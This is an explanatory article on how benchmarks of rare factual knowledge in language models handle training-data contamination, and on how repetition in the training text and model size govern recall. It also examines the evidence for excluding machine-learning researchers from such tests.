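# Excluding Machine Learning from Tests of Rare Knowledge: Training-Data Contamination and How Benchmarks Filter It

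## What tests of rare knowledge measure, and three ways they go wrong

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train it on a huge body of text, the training corpus, by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit that text. In the process, the parameters come to store many of the facts in the corpus, so a model can often name a country's capital or a novel's author without looking anything up.

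Tests of rare knowledge try to measure how much a model has learned. They use closed-book questions, often called probes, which a model must answer without a search engine or supplied documents. The questions ask for facts few people have written about, such as the founding year of a minor museum or the research field of a little-known academic. The test works only if these facts are rare in the training corpus. Facts about machine learning may not be, because so much online writing deals with the field. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) excludes machine-learning researchers for that reason.

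A model can answer wrongly even when it knows the fact, because it may have misread the question or failed to produce the answer. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a test of 18,000 questions, therefore uses plain wording, asks for short answers and invites the model to reply "unsure".

### The long tail

The difficulty of a probe depends on mention frequency, the number of documents in the training corpus that state a given fact about a given name. This is different from fame. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Mother Teresa's birth date, which some websites list as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. She is as famous as anyone in the test, but a model may still have learned only one of the dates.

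How often facts are mentioned roughly follows a power law. A few facts appear extremely often, while most, called the long tail, appear only a few times. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, found no agreed definition of the term in the literature. Their own definition covers small languages, poorly documented cultures, specialist fields, and events that are very recent or long forgotten.

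As an illustration, suppose a corpus contains a million different facts, ranked from most to least common, and the fact at rank *r* appears in 1,000,000 / *r* documents, rounded down. The top fact appears in a million documents, the thousandth in a thousand, and the hundred-thousandth in ten. The thousand most common facts, 0.1% of the list, account for more than half of all the statements in the corpus. About nine in ten facts appear in ten documents or fewer, and half appear in exactly one.

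A bigger corpus may not help, because new text brings new facts. If there were two million facts and each appeared in 2,000,000 / *r* documents, half would still appear exactly once. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) notes that in real data, too, the share of items that appear once often stays constant as power-law datasets grow.

Real catalogues look much like this. Sun and colleagues ranked films by their votes on the website IMDb and cut the list into three parts with equal numbers of votes. The top part held 767 titles, while the bottom part held 7.5 million, more than 99.9% of the total. Among scholars in DBLP, a computer-science bibliography, about 82% fell in the bottom part.

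### Why anyone asks about obscure facts

One reason is that questions about easy facts no longer distinguish good models from one another. Pan and colleagues built their test, ElephantBench, from web pages that a standard quality filter discards. Facts from such pages appear in only a handful of documents, and developers are unlikely to have repeated them on purpose during training. In the Qwen3.5 family, the 2-billion-parameter model failed on 81% of the questions and the 397-billion-parameter model on 8.5%.

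The three strongest models, though, failed on less than 3% of even these facts, which had nearly stopped working as a test for them. A stricter requirement, that the answer give both of two conflicting accounts, still separated models, and the best model scored 52% on it. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, some of which also became too easy. Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the benchmark, removed questions that had become too easy, and the best model answered 68% of the revised set correctly (*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 2026).

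Models are also prone to making up answers about rare facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A person's name gives no clue to their birthday, and only one of 365 possible dates is right, so a model that has not stored the date cannot work it out.

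From this they derive a minimum error rate. For facts without any pattern, a model that has had only its main training should err at least as often as the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the corpus. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, we should expect the model to invent answers for at least 20% of birthdays. In the million-fact corpus above, the minimum would be 50% if all the facts were as arbitrary as birthdays. Later training can teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages this, since a right answer earns a point and a wrong answer scores the same as a blank. AA-Omniscience deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer.

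Tests of rare knowledge can also help estimate a model's size, which many companies keep secret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a regular grading of AI companies on openness, gives Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for basic information about their models, a category that includes size. Every stored fact takes up some room in a model's parameters, so the number of rare facts it recalls sets a minimum for its parameter count. Li uses this to estimate parameter counts from accuracy on rare facts, to within about a factor of three either way. If a supposedly rare fact is actually common, it makes the estimate too high.

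### Counting something else

For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can make the obvious check, which is to search the training corpus and count occurrences. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports Stanford's transparency scores for 13 companies. The average fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported.

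New laws do little to help test designers. Orr (2026) explains in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that California and the European Union now require developers to publish summaries of their training datasets. A summary can show that a corpus includes scientific papers, but it is unlikely to give the number of documents that mention a particular scientist.

Designers therefore use a rarity proxy, a count that should rise and fall with mention frequency. They use votes and page views for films and books, and the number of published works or citations for academics. Pan and colleagues measure mention frequency more directly by counting documents in a web corpus, though that corpus may not match what each tested model trained on.

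A test designer who uses citations as a proxy for how often training documents state a fact assumes that the two are roughly proportional. Let *c* be a researcher's citations and *m* the number of training documents that state the fact in question, so that *m* = *k* × *c*, where *k* is the number of such documents per citation. If *k* is about the same for everyone, ranking people by citations also ranks them by *m*, and the designer doesn't need to know *k*. If *k* varies randomly from person to person, the errors largely average out over many questions, but they don't if *k* is much higher throughout one field.

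### Two researchers with 300 citations

Two hypothetical researchers, one in machine learning and one in computer architecture (the design of processors and memory systems), have 300 citations each. A designer who goes by citations therefore puts them in the same difficulty class. The probe about each researcher asks for their subfield and the title of one of their papers. If *k* is 0.2 for both, each has 60 training documents, and a model that can answer one probe can, luck aside, answer the other.

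**Test leakage.** *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) defines contamination as the appearance of evaluation datasets in training data. This can happen when someone posts the benchmark's questions and answers on a public website and a developer's crawler collects the page. A model that trained on the page may answer both questions correctly. The architect's question gets as much easier as the other, because the leak has nothing to do with either field. A model whose training ended before the posting gains nothing. A question about a third researcher with 300 citations who is missing from the leaked page would help reveal the leak, because the model that trained on the page should do no better on that question than before. Researchers look for leaks in several ways, including by comparing results on public and secret questions.

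**An over-represented field.** Suppose again that no page has leaked, and that only *k* changes. Bloggers explain the machine-learning researcher's paper, students summarise it, and programmers cite it in their code's documentation. *k* for this person is therefore 2, and 600 documents connect the name with the work, while the architect still has 60. A model that needs a couple of hundred mentions to learn such a fact will answer the question about the researcher and miss the one about the architect. It learned the researcher's work in the ordinary way, so its answer should count as knowledge. The mistake is in the difficulty class, which treats a fact with 600 mentions as if it had 60.

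An over-represented field can thus inflate a score even when no test question has leaked. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this, because the 600 documents are in the corpus whether or not anyone publishes the test. On AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis found that scores on public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models. This is good evidence against heavy leakage, but it doesn't measure whether some of the 42 topics are easier than they look.

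The tenfold gap in *k* is hypothetical, but a similar effect appears in real data. Li reports that three machine-learning researchers with between 215 and 303 citations were familiar to 43–57% of the models tested, while the figure for 32 computer architects, who had about ten times the citations on average, was 18%. The three researchers come from a small hand-picked audit, so they may not be typical.

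Writers use "contamination" in different ways. Many use it only for leaked test items, whereas Li applies it to machine-learning questions whether or not they have leaked. Others, such as *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), distinguish between exposure to the test items themselves and exposure to a large amount of similar material. The paper compares two hypothetical models, one that has seen three school mathematics problems and another that has seen 10,000. The next problem is a different sort of test for each model, even if neither has seen it before.

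*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) examined how much material of this kind can shift a score. It compared 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At equal computing effort, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. When the researchers gave every model the same extra training on similar tasks, the difference almost disappeared.

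Memorised test items are an unlikely cause. On ARC, another question set, newer models had no lead until the group recast the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, which gave them a lead of 12 points. The newer models had apparently practised that format more. This is only a parallel to the case of the two researchers, because answering in a format is a skill, while a paper title is something a model has either stored or not. The cure doesn't carry over either, because extra training on the architect's paper would give every model the answer.

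A case from *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) is closer, since it does depend on stored facts. One test there asked models to give the weekday for a date in a set of exercise records. None of those records were in the training data, so the standard search for duplicates found nothing. But a date falls on the same weekday in every table, and the pairing the researchers looked up appeared in 844 unrelated training records, so a model could recall the answer without calculating it.

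**Guessable answers.** Suppose again that two researchers appear in 60 documents each, but the probe asks only for their subfield. A model that has never come across either name can answer "machine learning" for both, because the field is large and much discussed, which makes it the most likely answer. The guess is right for one researcher and wrong for the other. If a third of the researchers in a test worked in machine learning, a model could score 33% by giving this answer every time, with nothing stored about any of them. When grading doesn't penalize wrong answers, guessing never scores worse than declining to answer.

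Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and all three made one up. Two of the invented titles contain the words "machine learning". Those two answers would probably have counted as correct if the question had asked only for Kalai's field.

On the shortened probe, a model could score high on the machine-learning researcher because it learned from 600 documents, or because it saw none and guessed a popular field. Asking for a paper title as well distinguishes the two cases, because a model can hardly guess a title. It doesn't remove the advantage of having seen the 600 documents, since the model can learn both the field and the title from them.

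## How repetition in the training text and model size determine recall

The example of the two researchers assumed that a model is more likely to recall a fact if more documents state it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) were among the first to check this against real training text. They mainly studied two model families with public training corpora, GPT-Neo (up to 20 billion parameters) and BLOOM (up to 176 billion).

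"Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" estimates how often a fact appears in the training text by counting the documents that contain both the name in the question and the name in the answer, since a search can't cover every possible wording of the fact. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", it counts the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when around ten documents contained both names, and more than 55% when ten thousand did.

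Counting the documents that mention both of a question's names is a crude measure of how often the training text states the fact. The group read one counted document for each of 300 questions, and only 33% contained enough to answer the question, so the number of real statements may be about a third of the count. Counting documents that mention just one of the names worked even less well. For questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, that count had no relation to accuracy.

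People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested the cause directly. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, deleted every document that paired the names for a sample of questions, and trained the model again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had lost many documents but changed little on those that had lost only a few, most of which the first model had also got wrong. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus and shortened the second training run, which may explain part of the drop. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes similar experiments in which adding documents helped models learn facts and removing them hindered learning, though neither worked every time.

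Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each trivia question in five public corpora. The rankings by document count agreed closely, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A count in one large web corpus is therefore a fair guide to the count in another, at least for trivia, which helps anyone who can't see a company's training corpus. Most of the questions had between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents, so the agreement may be weaker for rarer facts.

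Accuracy also rose with model size. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy increased linearly with the logarithm of its parameter count. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from this trend and estimated that a model would need more than a quintillion (10^18) parameters to match people. That estimate now looks far too high, since the best models already recall nearly all the rare facts in ElephantBench and are very unlikely to be close to that size.

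### What each repetition does

During training, a model reads a sentence such as "Gracie Howell was born in St. Louis" piece by piece and predicts what comes next. If it gives "St. Louis" a low probability, the training procedure changes the parameters slightly to raise that probability. One change is usually too small to make "St. Louis" the most probable prediction, and changes made for other documents can partly undo it. With enough repetitions, the changes add up and "St. Louis" becomes the most probable prediction.

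Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, describe recall as progress that builds up until it passes a threshold. To count repetitions exactly, they invented 20,000 people and scattered their biographies through ordinary web text. Some people appeared once, others 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 256 times. A small model, with about 40 million parameters, rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer during training. Its recall rose from 20% to 80% as the number of appearances increased from roughly 10 to 100.

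*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports a similar curve for models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy on invented facts rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. The test was multiple-choice, which makes lucky guesses more likely, so its numbers aren't directly comparable with Lu and Zhang's. The paper also suggests that accuracy seems to rise more slowly in studies of real text because many of the documents those studies count mention the name without stating the fact.

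These numbers don't carry over to commercial models, which are thousands of times larger and can learn from far fewer exposures, but the shape of the curve probably does. Ten times as many documents can greatly improve recall of a fact on the steep part of the curve, but make no difference if the model already recalls the fact.

Recall depends on what share of the training text a set of facts makes up, as well as on how often each fact appears, because the model has to learn the rest of the text too. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 70 million parameters on web text mixed with 320,000 invented biographies. When biographies made up 20% of the text, the model had learned almost none of them even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Accuracy began to climb once their share passed 30%.

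Gu and colleagues explain this as a packing problem. A small model can't store everything, so training uses its limited capacity for whatever most improves its predictions. Until biographies make up enough of the training text, learning patterns in ordinary web text improves predictions more. A larger model has capacity left over, so it starts learning biographies when they make up a smaller share of the text.

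Models recall a passage less well when the same number of repetitions is spread through a larger corpus, an effect called dilution. *Hubble* (2025) tested this by training models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 and 500 billion tokens (word pieces), with and without inserted passages.

Two models of the same size, trained on the same text, can also differ in how many rare facts they recall because of how they were trained. Lu and Zhang compared ordinary training with a method that saves computation by doing much of the arithmetic with 4-bit numbers. The 4-bit method needed 1.3 to 1.5 times as many exposures for the same recall, although the usual measure of prediction error differed by only 0.5% to 2%.

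A model may also have stored a fact without being able to produce it when asked. In an experiment in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), a model trained on facts written only as plain statements recalled none of 300 test facts when the prompt was a list to complete. The researchers then rewrote 20% of the facts, none of them among the 300, as various kinds of request other than list completion, and the model completed 74% of the lists correctly. Rewording facts as further statements barely helped. Recall depends partly on whether the training text contains enough examples of people asking for facts.

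### Why larger models hold more rare facts

Researchers measure a model's stored knowledge in bits. Identifying one of two equally likely options takes one bit, and identifying one of *K* equally likely options takes log₂ *K* bits. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) uses invented biographies in which each birth date is one of 12 months × 28 days × 200 years = 67,200 possibilities, so it takes about 16 bits.

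Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on only such biographies and calculated how many bits each model must have stored to recall as much as it did. With 1,000 exposures per fact, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, so a birth date took up the equivalent of eight parameters. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter.

Adding junk text to the training data hurt the rarer facts most. With seven parts junk to one part useful text, the models stored about 20 times less of the useful knowledge when each fact appeared 100 times in training, but only 1.3 times less when each appeared 1,000 times. Starting every useful passage with a special marker reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold, because the models learned which text was worth remembering. A website's name at the top of a page might have a similar effect.

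Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings instead. Random strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. Their models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. The common estimate of 2 to 4 bits comes from this result and Allen-Zhu and Li's. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for models that memorised random labels, so the estimate doesn't hold in every case.

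Limited storage can cause errors even on facts a model has seen many times. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, consider a learner with *B* bits of memory and *M* unrelated facts, each with *K* equally likely answers. The learner can in principle store every fact if *B*/*M* is at least log₂ *K*, but some errors are unavoidable if it is smaller. With ten possible answers and 160 bits, the lowest possible error rate is about 1% for 50 facts and 65% for 500, compared with 90% for random guessing.

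Their experiments on real models showed the same pattern. They taught invented facts to existing models while limiting how much of each model could change. The more facts they taught, the more of those facts the model got wrong. Allowing more of the model to change delayed the decline in accuracy.

The calculation treats all facts as equally important, but in training, recalling a common fact improves many more predictions than recalling a rare one. Models therefore tend to use their available storage for common facts first, and extra parameters go largely to rarer facts. This is why Li can use rare facts to estimate a model's size.

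### How much size is a tenfold increase in coverage worth?

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) combined model size and exposure in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from "Health", with 8.5 million published works, to "School dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32. The models produced 8,913 references.

An automated service, SourceVerify, looked up each reference in bibliographic databases and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with the real record. Matching details raised the reference's score and contradictory ones lowered it. A language model scored the reference's relevance to the topic, and the product of the two scores gave a quality score between 0 and 1. Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so the other team members compared its ratings with those of human reviewers. The ratings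 matched in 94% of cases. All the mismatches were real papers that the service had failed to confirm, so it never passed an invented one.

The smallest models mostly made references up. Of the nine references that Llama 3.2 1B, with a billion parameters, gave on political science, eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Larger models recalled more obscure work. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. This supports using citation counts as a proxy for rarity, at least within the literature these topics cover.

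Smith and colleagues fitted their formula to 16 models that use all their parameters for every word:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ)

Here *P* is the number of parameters in billions and *S* is the number of published works on the topic in OpenAlex, a bibliographic database. The function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)) is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The fitted values are α = 1.48, β = 0.46 and γ = −5.19.

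For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula gives a quality of 0.35 on a topic with 10,000 works and 0.46 on a topic with 100,000. To reach 0.46 on the smaller topic, a model would need enough extra parameters to raise α log₁₀ *P* by β, which means multiplying its size by 10^(β/α) = 10^0.31, or about 2.0, to give 143 billion parameters. A tenfold increase in a topic's coverage therefore raises quality about as much as doubling the model's size.

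The paper also gives straight-line slopes of 0.224 for size and 0.080 for topic. These shouldn't be combined to get a factor, which would be 2.3, because the size slope comes from Llama models alone and the topic slope from all four families in the fit. A second joint fit, based only on whether the model recalled the exact title of a real paper, gives a factor of 1.8.

| Fit | Size coefficient | Topic coefficient | Increase in size equal to ten times the coverage |
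|---|---|---|---|
| Joint fit, graded quality | 1.48 | 0.46 | 2.0 times |
| Joint fit, exact title | 2.08 | 0.52 | 1.8 times |
| Separate straight lines (not comparable) | 0.224 | 0.080 | 2.3 times |

A model one-tenth the size would need about 1,650 times as many works on the topic (10^(1.48/0.46)) to reach the same recall.

Model size alone explains 42% of the variation in quality across the 16 models, and adding topic raises this to 60%. Within single model families, these two factors explain 74–94%. Much of the remaining variation across the 16 models comes from differences in how developers train them. For example, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32, while Qwen3 8B, which is the same size, scored 0.05.

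Predictions far outside the tested range are unreliable. The largest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout, but their published coefficients give about 33 trillion.

The biggest weakness is that *S* counts works on a topic, whereas a model learns a fact from the documents that state it. A new paper on malaria may repeat an old one's title by citing it, but it also adds a new title to learn. So a topic with ten times as many papers probably has less than ten times as many mentions of each one. A broad topic also has more acceptable answers. A model asked about health can list the ten papers it recalls best out of millions, but on rural school dropout there are only a few dozen to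 choose from.

A tenfold rise in mentions of a single fact therefore probably improves recall more than doubling the model's size does. Smith and colleagues assume that mention frequency grows as *S*^δ, with δ no greater than 1, but they couldn't measure δ without the training corpora. If δ were 0.5, a tenfold rise in mentions would correspond to a hundredfold rise in *S* and would improve recall about as much as a fourfold increase in model size.

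### Each fact needs its own repetitions

Even a count of documents about one institution can mislead, because most of them leave out most facts about it. Li compared questions that ask for the name of an institution or place, given some details, with questions that ask when it was founded or opened. The table groups the questions by how many Wikipedia language editions cover the subject and shows the average share of models that answered correctly.

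| Wikipedia editions | Questions | Name | Year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 126 | 30% | 26% | 4 points |
| 6–15 | 127 | 61% | 53% | 8 points |
| 16 or more | 39 | 73% | 47% | 26 points |

Thousands of documents may mention a famous bridge, and nearly all of them repeat its name, but only a few give the year it opened. Additional coverage therefore helps a model learn the name much more than the year, so the gap in recall between the two widens as a bridge becomes more famous.

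The last row contains only 39 questions, and the rows may differ in the kinds of subject they include. This could affect the comparison, because models recall founding years much better for some kinds of subject than for others. They gave the right year about 20 percentage points more often for journals than the number of Wikipedia editions would predict, and 31 points less often for towns and other places. Li's explanation is that bibliographies are full of journal names and publication dates, whereas a town's founding date usually appears in one history section, and most other mentions of the town are about things like weather, sport or transport.

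## Why machine-learning researchers may be over-represented

The amount written about researchers may differ between fields, just as it differs between journals and towns. Li argues that people write more about machine-learning researchers than about other academics with the same number of citations. Li's data cover several hundred computer scientists, but only a handful of them work in machine learning.

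### More text for each citation

In the example of the two researchers, *k* was the number of training documents per citation that state a fact about a researcher. A field can have a high *k* because more of the papers that cite its researchers are in the training corpus, or because people write more about those researchers outside academic papers. As a rough model, *k* = *a* + *b*, where *a* is the share of citing papers in the corpus and *b* is the number of other training documents about the researcher per citation.

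Suppose 90% of the papers that cite the machine-learning researcher are free to download, compared with 20% for the architect, and nobody writes anything else about either. Then *k* is 0.9 for the researcher and 0.2 for the architect, a ratio of 4.5. To produce the tenfold gap in the earlier example, bloggers, teachers and programmers would have to write another 1.1 documents per citation about the researcher and none about the architect.

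Machine-learning researchers usually post their papers on arXiv, a free online archive that crawlers can copy easily, but so do many physicists and mathematicians and some computer architects. The share of a training corpus that comes from arXiv therefore wouldn't establish whether machine-learning researchers are over-represented, and neither would the share that is code or writing about AI. That would require counting the documents that pair each researcher's name with their work. Li didn't count these, but someone could do so in a public corpus, as Kandpal and colleagues did for trivia questions.

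Software is another possible source. When a method becomes popular, programmers publish versions of it in code repositories, and the documentation may name the researcher who devised it. Model cards, the pages on which developers describe a model they have released, may also name the researcher. Li mentions both, along with tutorials, course materials, blog posts and news coverage, but gives a number only for software, which is how many users had starred a repository on the code-sharing site GitHub. Stars indicate how popular a program is, but not how many documents name its author.

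Li also writes that machine-learning labs produce "orders of magnitude more Twitter, blog, and podcast content per paper" than labs that work on computer systems, but gives no counts. Podcasts reach a text corpus only through transcripts and show notes, and tweets may hardly reach it at all. A commenter in the discussion thread *NameRank the Model Knows Your Project Not You* points out that Twitter works hard to block crawlers, and that even Grok, made within Twitter's own group of companies, doesn't seem to be trained much on tweets.

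Two other stories from the thread suggest that a large readership isn't enough. Jarrett Ye, who created the flashcard-scheduling software FSRS, also founded a translation group with 140,000 followers on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, yet only 10 of 37 models recognised the group. Another commenter had made a personal website as easy to copy as possible, but most of the models that recognised this person seemed to do so because of the person's decade-old contributions to software projects. These are only anecdotes, but they fit the idea that code repositories spread names well.

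### Citations and recognition among 345 computer scientists

Li asked 140 models about 345 computer scientists and calculated each person's recognition rate, the share of models that showed real knowledge of them. Citations and recognition had a rank correlation of 0.575, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The table shows how recognition rises with citations.

| Citations | Researchers | Average recognition | Recognised by most models |
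|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 36 | 7% | 0% |
| 100–499 | 78 | 16% | 10% |
| 500–999 | 47 | 24% | 19% |
| 1,000–4,999 | 111 | 38% | 37% |
| 5,000–9,999 | 41 | 52% | 61% |
| 10,000 or more | 32 | 59% | 69% |

Citations predict the average recognition of a large group fairly well, but not how widely any one person is recognized. Citations and the h-index, which combines the number of a researcher's papers with how often others cite them, together explain about 35% of the variation in recognition.

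The other 65% shouldn't be attributed to differences between fields, because other factors, such as a researcher's name, also affect recognition. At similar citation counts, models recognised on average 23% of researchers with common East Asian names and 45% of those with unusual names, presumably because a shared name makes it harder to connect a person with their work.

Errors in the citation counts also weaken the correlation, so they may account for some of the variation that citations don't seem to explain. The counts come from OpenAlex, which sometimes credits a researcher with a namesake's papers. In a later automatic check, Li found that 59 of the 345 researchers shared their exact name with a different researcher who had at least 100 citations. Li dropped those 59 from the benchmark's scores, but the recognition analysis still covers all 345.

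Li also compared recognition by field:

| Field | Researchers | Average citations | Average recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information retrieval | 7 | 10,497 | 57% |
| Programming languages | 43 | 2,596 | 44% |
| Database systems | 7 | 3,670 | 43% |
| Data mining | 6 | 7,039 | 37% |
| Computer networking | 60 | 7,840 | 35% |
| Distributed systems | 42 | 2,206 | 31% |
| Natural language processing | 7 | 1,569 | 30% |
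| Computer security | 62 | 2,597 | 28% |
| Computer vision | 9 | 10,347 | 28% |
| Operating systems | 38 | 3,718 | 28% |
| Embedded systems | 11 | 1,414 | 28% |
| Human–computer interaction | 7 | 10,051 | 26% |
| Theoretical computer science | 11 | 7,563 | 20% |
| Computer architecture | 32 | 3,151 | 18% |

The most useful comparison is between programming languages and computer architecture, because both groups are fairly large. Architecture researchers had slightly more citations on average but were recognized less than half as often. The difference in recognition rates was 26 percentage points. If rates within a field have a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points. So recognition seems to differ between fields at equal citations, even with machine learning left out.

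Li's explanation is that programming languages attract more tutorials, course materials and documentation. That is plausible, but Li didn't measure it. Average citations can also mislead because a few very high counts pull them up. One false record of 46,000 citations would raise the average of a 32-person field by about 1,400.

The table has no row for machine learning because Li had already removed researchers whose main field it is. It does include natural language processing and computer vision, which rely heavily on machine learning and are constantly written about. Researchers in these two fields averaged 30% and 28%, slightly below the 31% for the whole set, even though the vision researchers averaged more than 10,000 citations each. Their scores should have been higher if the sheer amount of text about AI made everyone near the field familiar.

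This is weak evidence against a general AI advantage. With the same assumed spread, the average for seven people has a margin of error of about 22 points, so the true average for natural language processing could be above 50%.

### Twenty hand-picked researchers

Li's direct evidence about machine learning comes from an audit of 20 researchers. Li looked for machine-learning and computer-systems researchers with many or few citations and high or low recognition, then checked whether each had a personal site or a Wikipedia page, how popular their software was, whether others had written tutorials or blog posts about their work, and how unusual their name was. No machine-learning researcher in the audit had a recognition rate below 43%, and some of them were doctoral students. Li names 15 of the 20, shown here with their citations and recognition rates.

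| | Machine learning | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Many citations, high recognition | Tri Dao (3,000; 100%), Raghunathan (4,700; 100%), A. Gu (3,000; 86%) | Joachims (53,000; 97%), Gerla (54,000; 89%) |
| Many citations, low recognition | None | Yan Jiao (46,000, a namesake's; 6%), Xinming Wang (45,000, a namesake's; 1%), Dan Suciu (24,000; 18%) |
| Few citations, high recognition | M. Chen (215; 57%), Eyuboglu (267; 57%), Dunlap (303; 43%) | Psaras (318; 69%), Micinski (850; 59%), Lysecky (382; 54%) |
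| Few citations, low recognition | None | Q. Rao (15; 0%) |

In the third row, the systems researchers are at least as well known as the machine-learning ones. Psaras has about as many citations as Dunlap but much higher recognition. The case for a machine-learning advantage therefore rests on the two empty cells, which are not convincing evidence.

Two of the three highly cited but little-known systems researchers are credited with someone else's citations. (Li's text counts three such errors among four people.) The third, Dan Suciu, works on databases, which Li's definition of systems doesn't include. The column also includes a Joachims with 53,000 citations, presumably Thorsten Joachims, who is best known for his work in machine learning.

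The bottom row compares people with very different citation counts. Rao has 15, while the least-cited machine-learning researcher has 215. Nobody with fewer than 50 citations in the full set of 345 had a recognition rate above 15%, so Rao's 0% would be unsurprising in any field. A fair test would compare Rao with machine-learning researchers who have about 15 citations, but Li names none.

Six machine-learning researchers would be too few even if Li had drawn them at random. If 39% of all machine-learning researchers had recognition rates below 43%, a random draw of six would include nobody below 43% about one time in twenty (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). But Li chose people to fill the cells rather than at random, and doesn't say how many machine-learning researchers were available.

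Li's filter had also removed most of the machine-learning field before the audit began. Tri Dao and Eyuboglu appear in the analysis of the 345, so they presumably passed the filter under another field's label. People who publish across two fields may be better known or less well known than those who stay in one, so they are a poor basis for judging machine learning as a whole.

Among all researchers with 100–499 citations, average recognition was 16%, and only one in ten was recognized by most models, compared with two of the three little-cited machine-learning researchers. This makes it plausible that machine-learning researchers have a real advantage in recognition, which is worth checking on a larger sample.

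Another reason to check is that *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by Sturb and LawrenceC, criticised an earlier version of Li's paper as hasty and noted that an AI coding tool had written much of the code. Li corrected the scoring in response. Anyone can redo the analysis, because the project's public code repository, Pine AI's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes (IKP)* (2026), includes recognition rates and citation counts for individual researchers.

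### Does the field matter, or the tool?

The best-known people in the audit are also each associated with a named project or product. Tri Dao created FlashAttention, a widely used method for speeding up language models. Outside machine learning, Psaras is associated with IPFS, a file-sharing system, Lysecky with the interactive textbooks zyBooks, and Micinski with a free YouTube course. Perhaps models learn more about people who made something with its own name, and machine learning simply has many such people.

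Li found support for this in the full set. Researchers with a Wikipedia page, or with software that had at least 10,000 stars on GitHub, all had recognition rates of 86% or more, whatever their citation count. The rest averaged 34% at similar citation counts. The groups aren't entirely comparable, because people get Wikipedia pages for being well known, and that accounts for some of the gap.

A larger study allows a better test. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models what they knew about 4,685 people and things in 54 groups. An answer counted only if it contained a specific, true fact that the question hadn't given away. The average scores for some of the groups were:

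| Group | Average recognition |
|---|---|
| Named machine-learning methods | 92% |
| Originators of named methods | 65% |
| Computer-science faculty | 55% |
| Authors of prize-winning papers | 53% |
| Working researchers | 40% |
| Authors of the DeepSeek-V3 report | 10% |
| Authors of the GPT-5 system card | 9% |

The last two groups are people who worked on famous AI models. OpenAI's system card describes how the company tested GPT-5, and the DeepSeek report explains how the Chinese company built its model. Few AI products have had more written about them, yet language models have learned almost nothing about most of the people on the author lists. Working in AI, even on its best-known products, isn't enough to make someone familiar to a language model.

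Some of the 36 models finished training before these recent documents appeared, so Li and Shi compared models trained before and after each publication. Newer models recognize almost everyone more often, so the authors' gains have to be measured against those of other groups, and they were smaller. Recognition of the DeepSeek authors rose by 11 points, against 35 for the comparison groups, and recognition of the GPT-5 authors fell by a point while the comparison groups gained 16.

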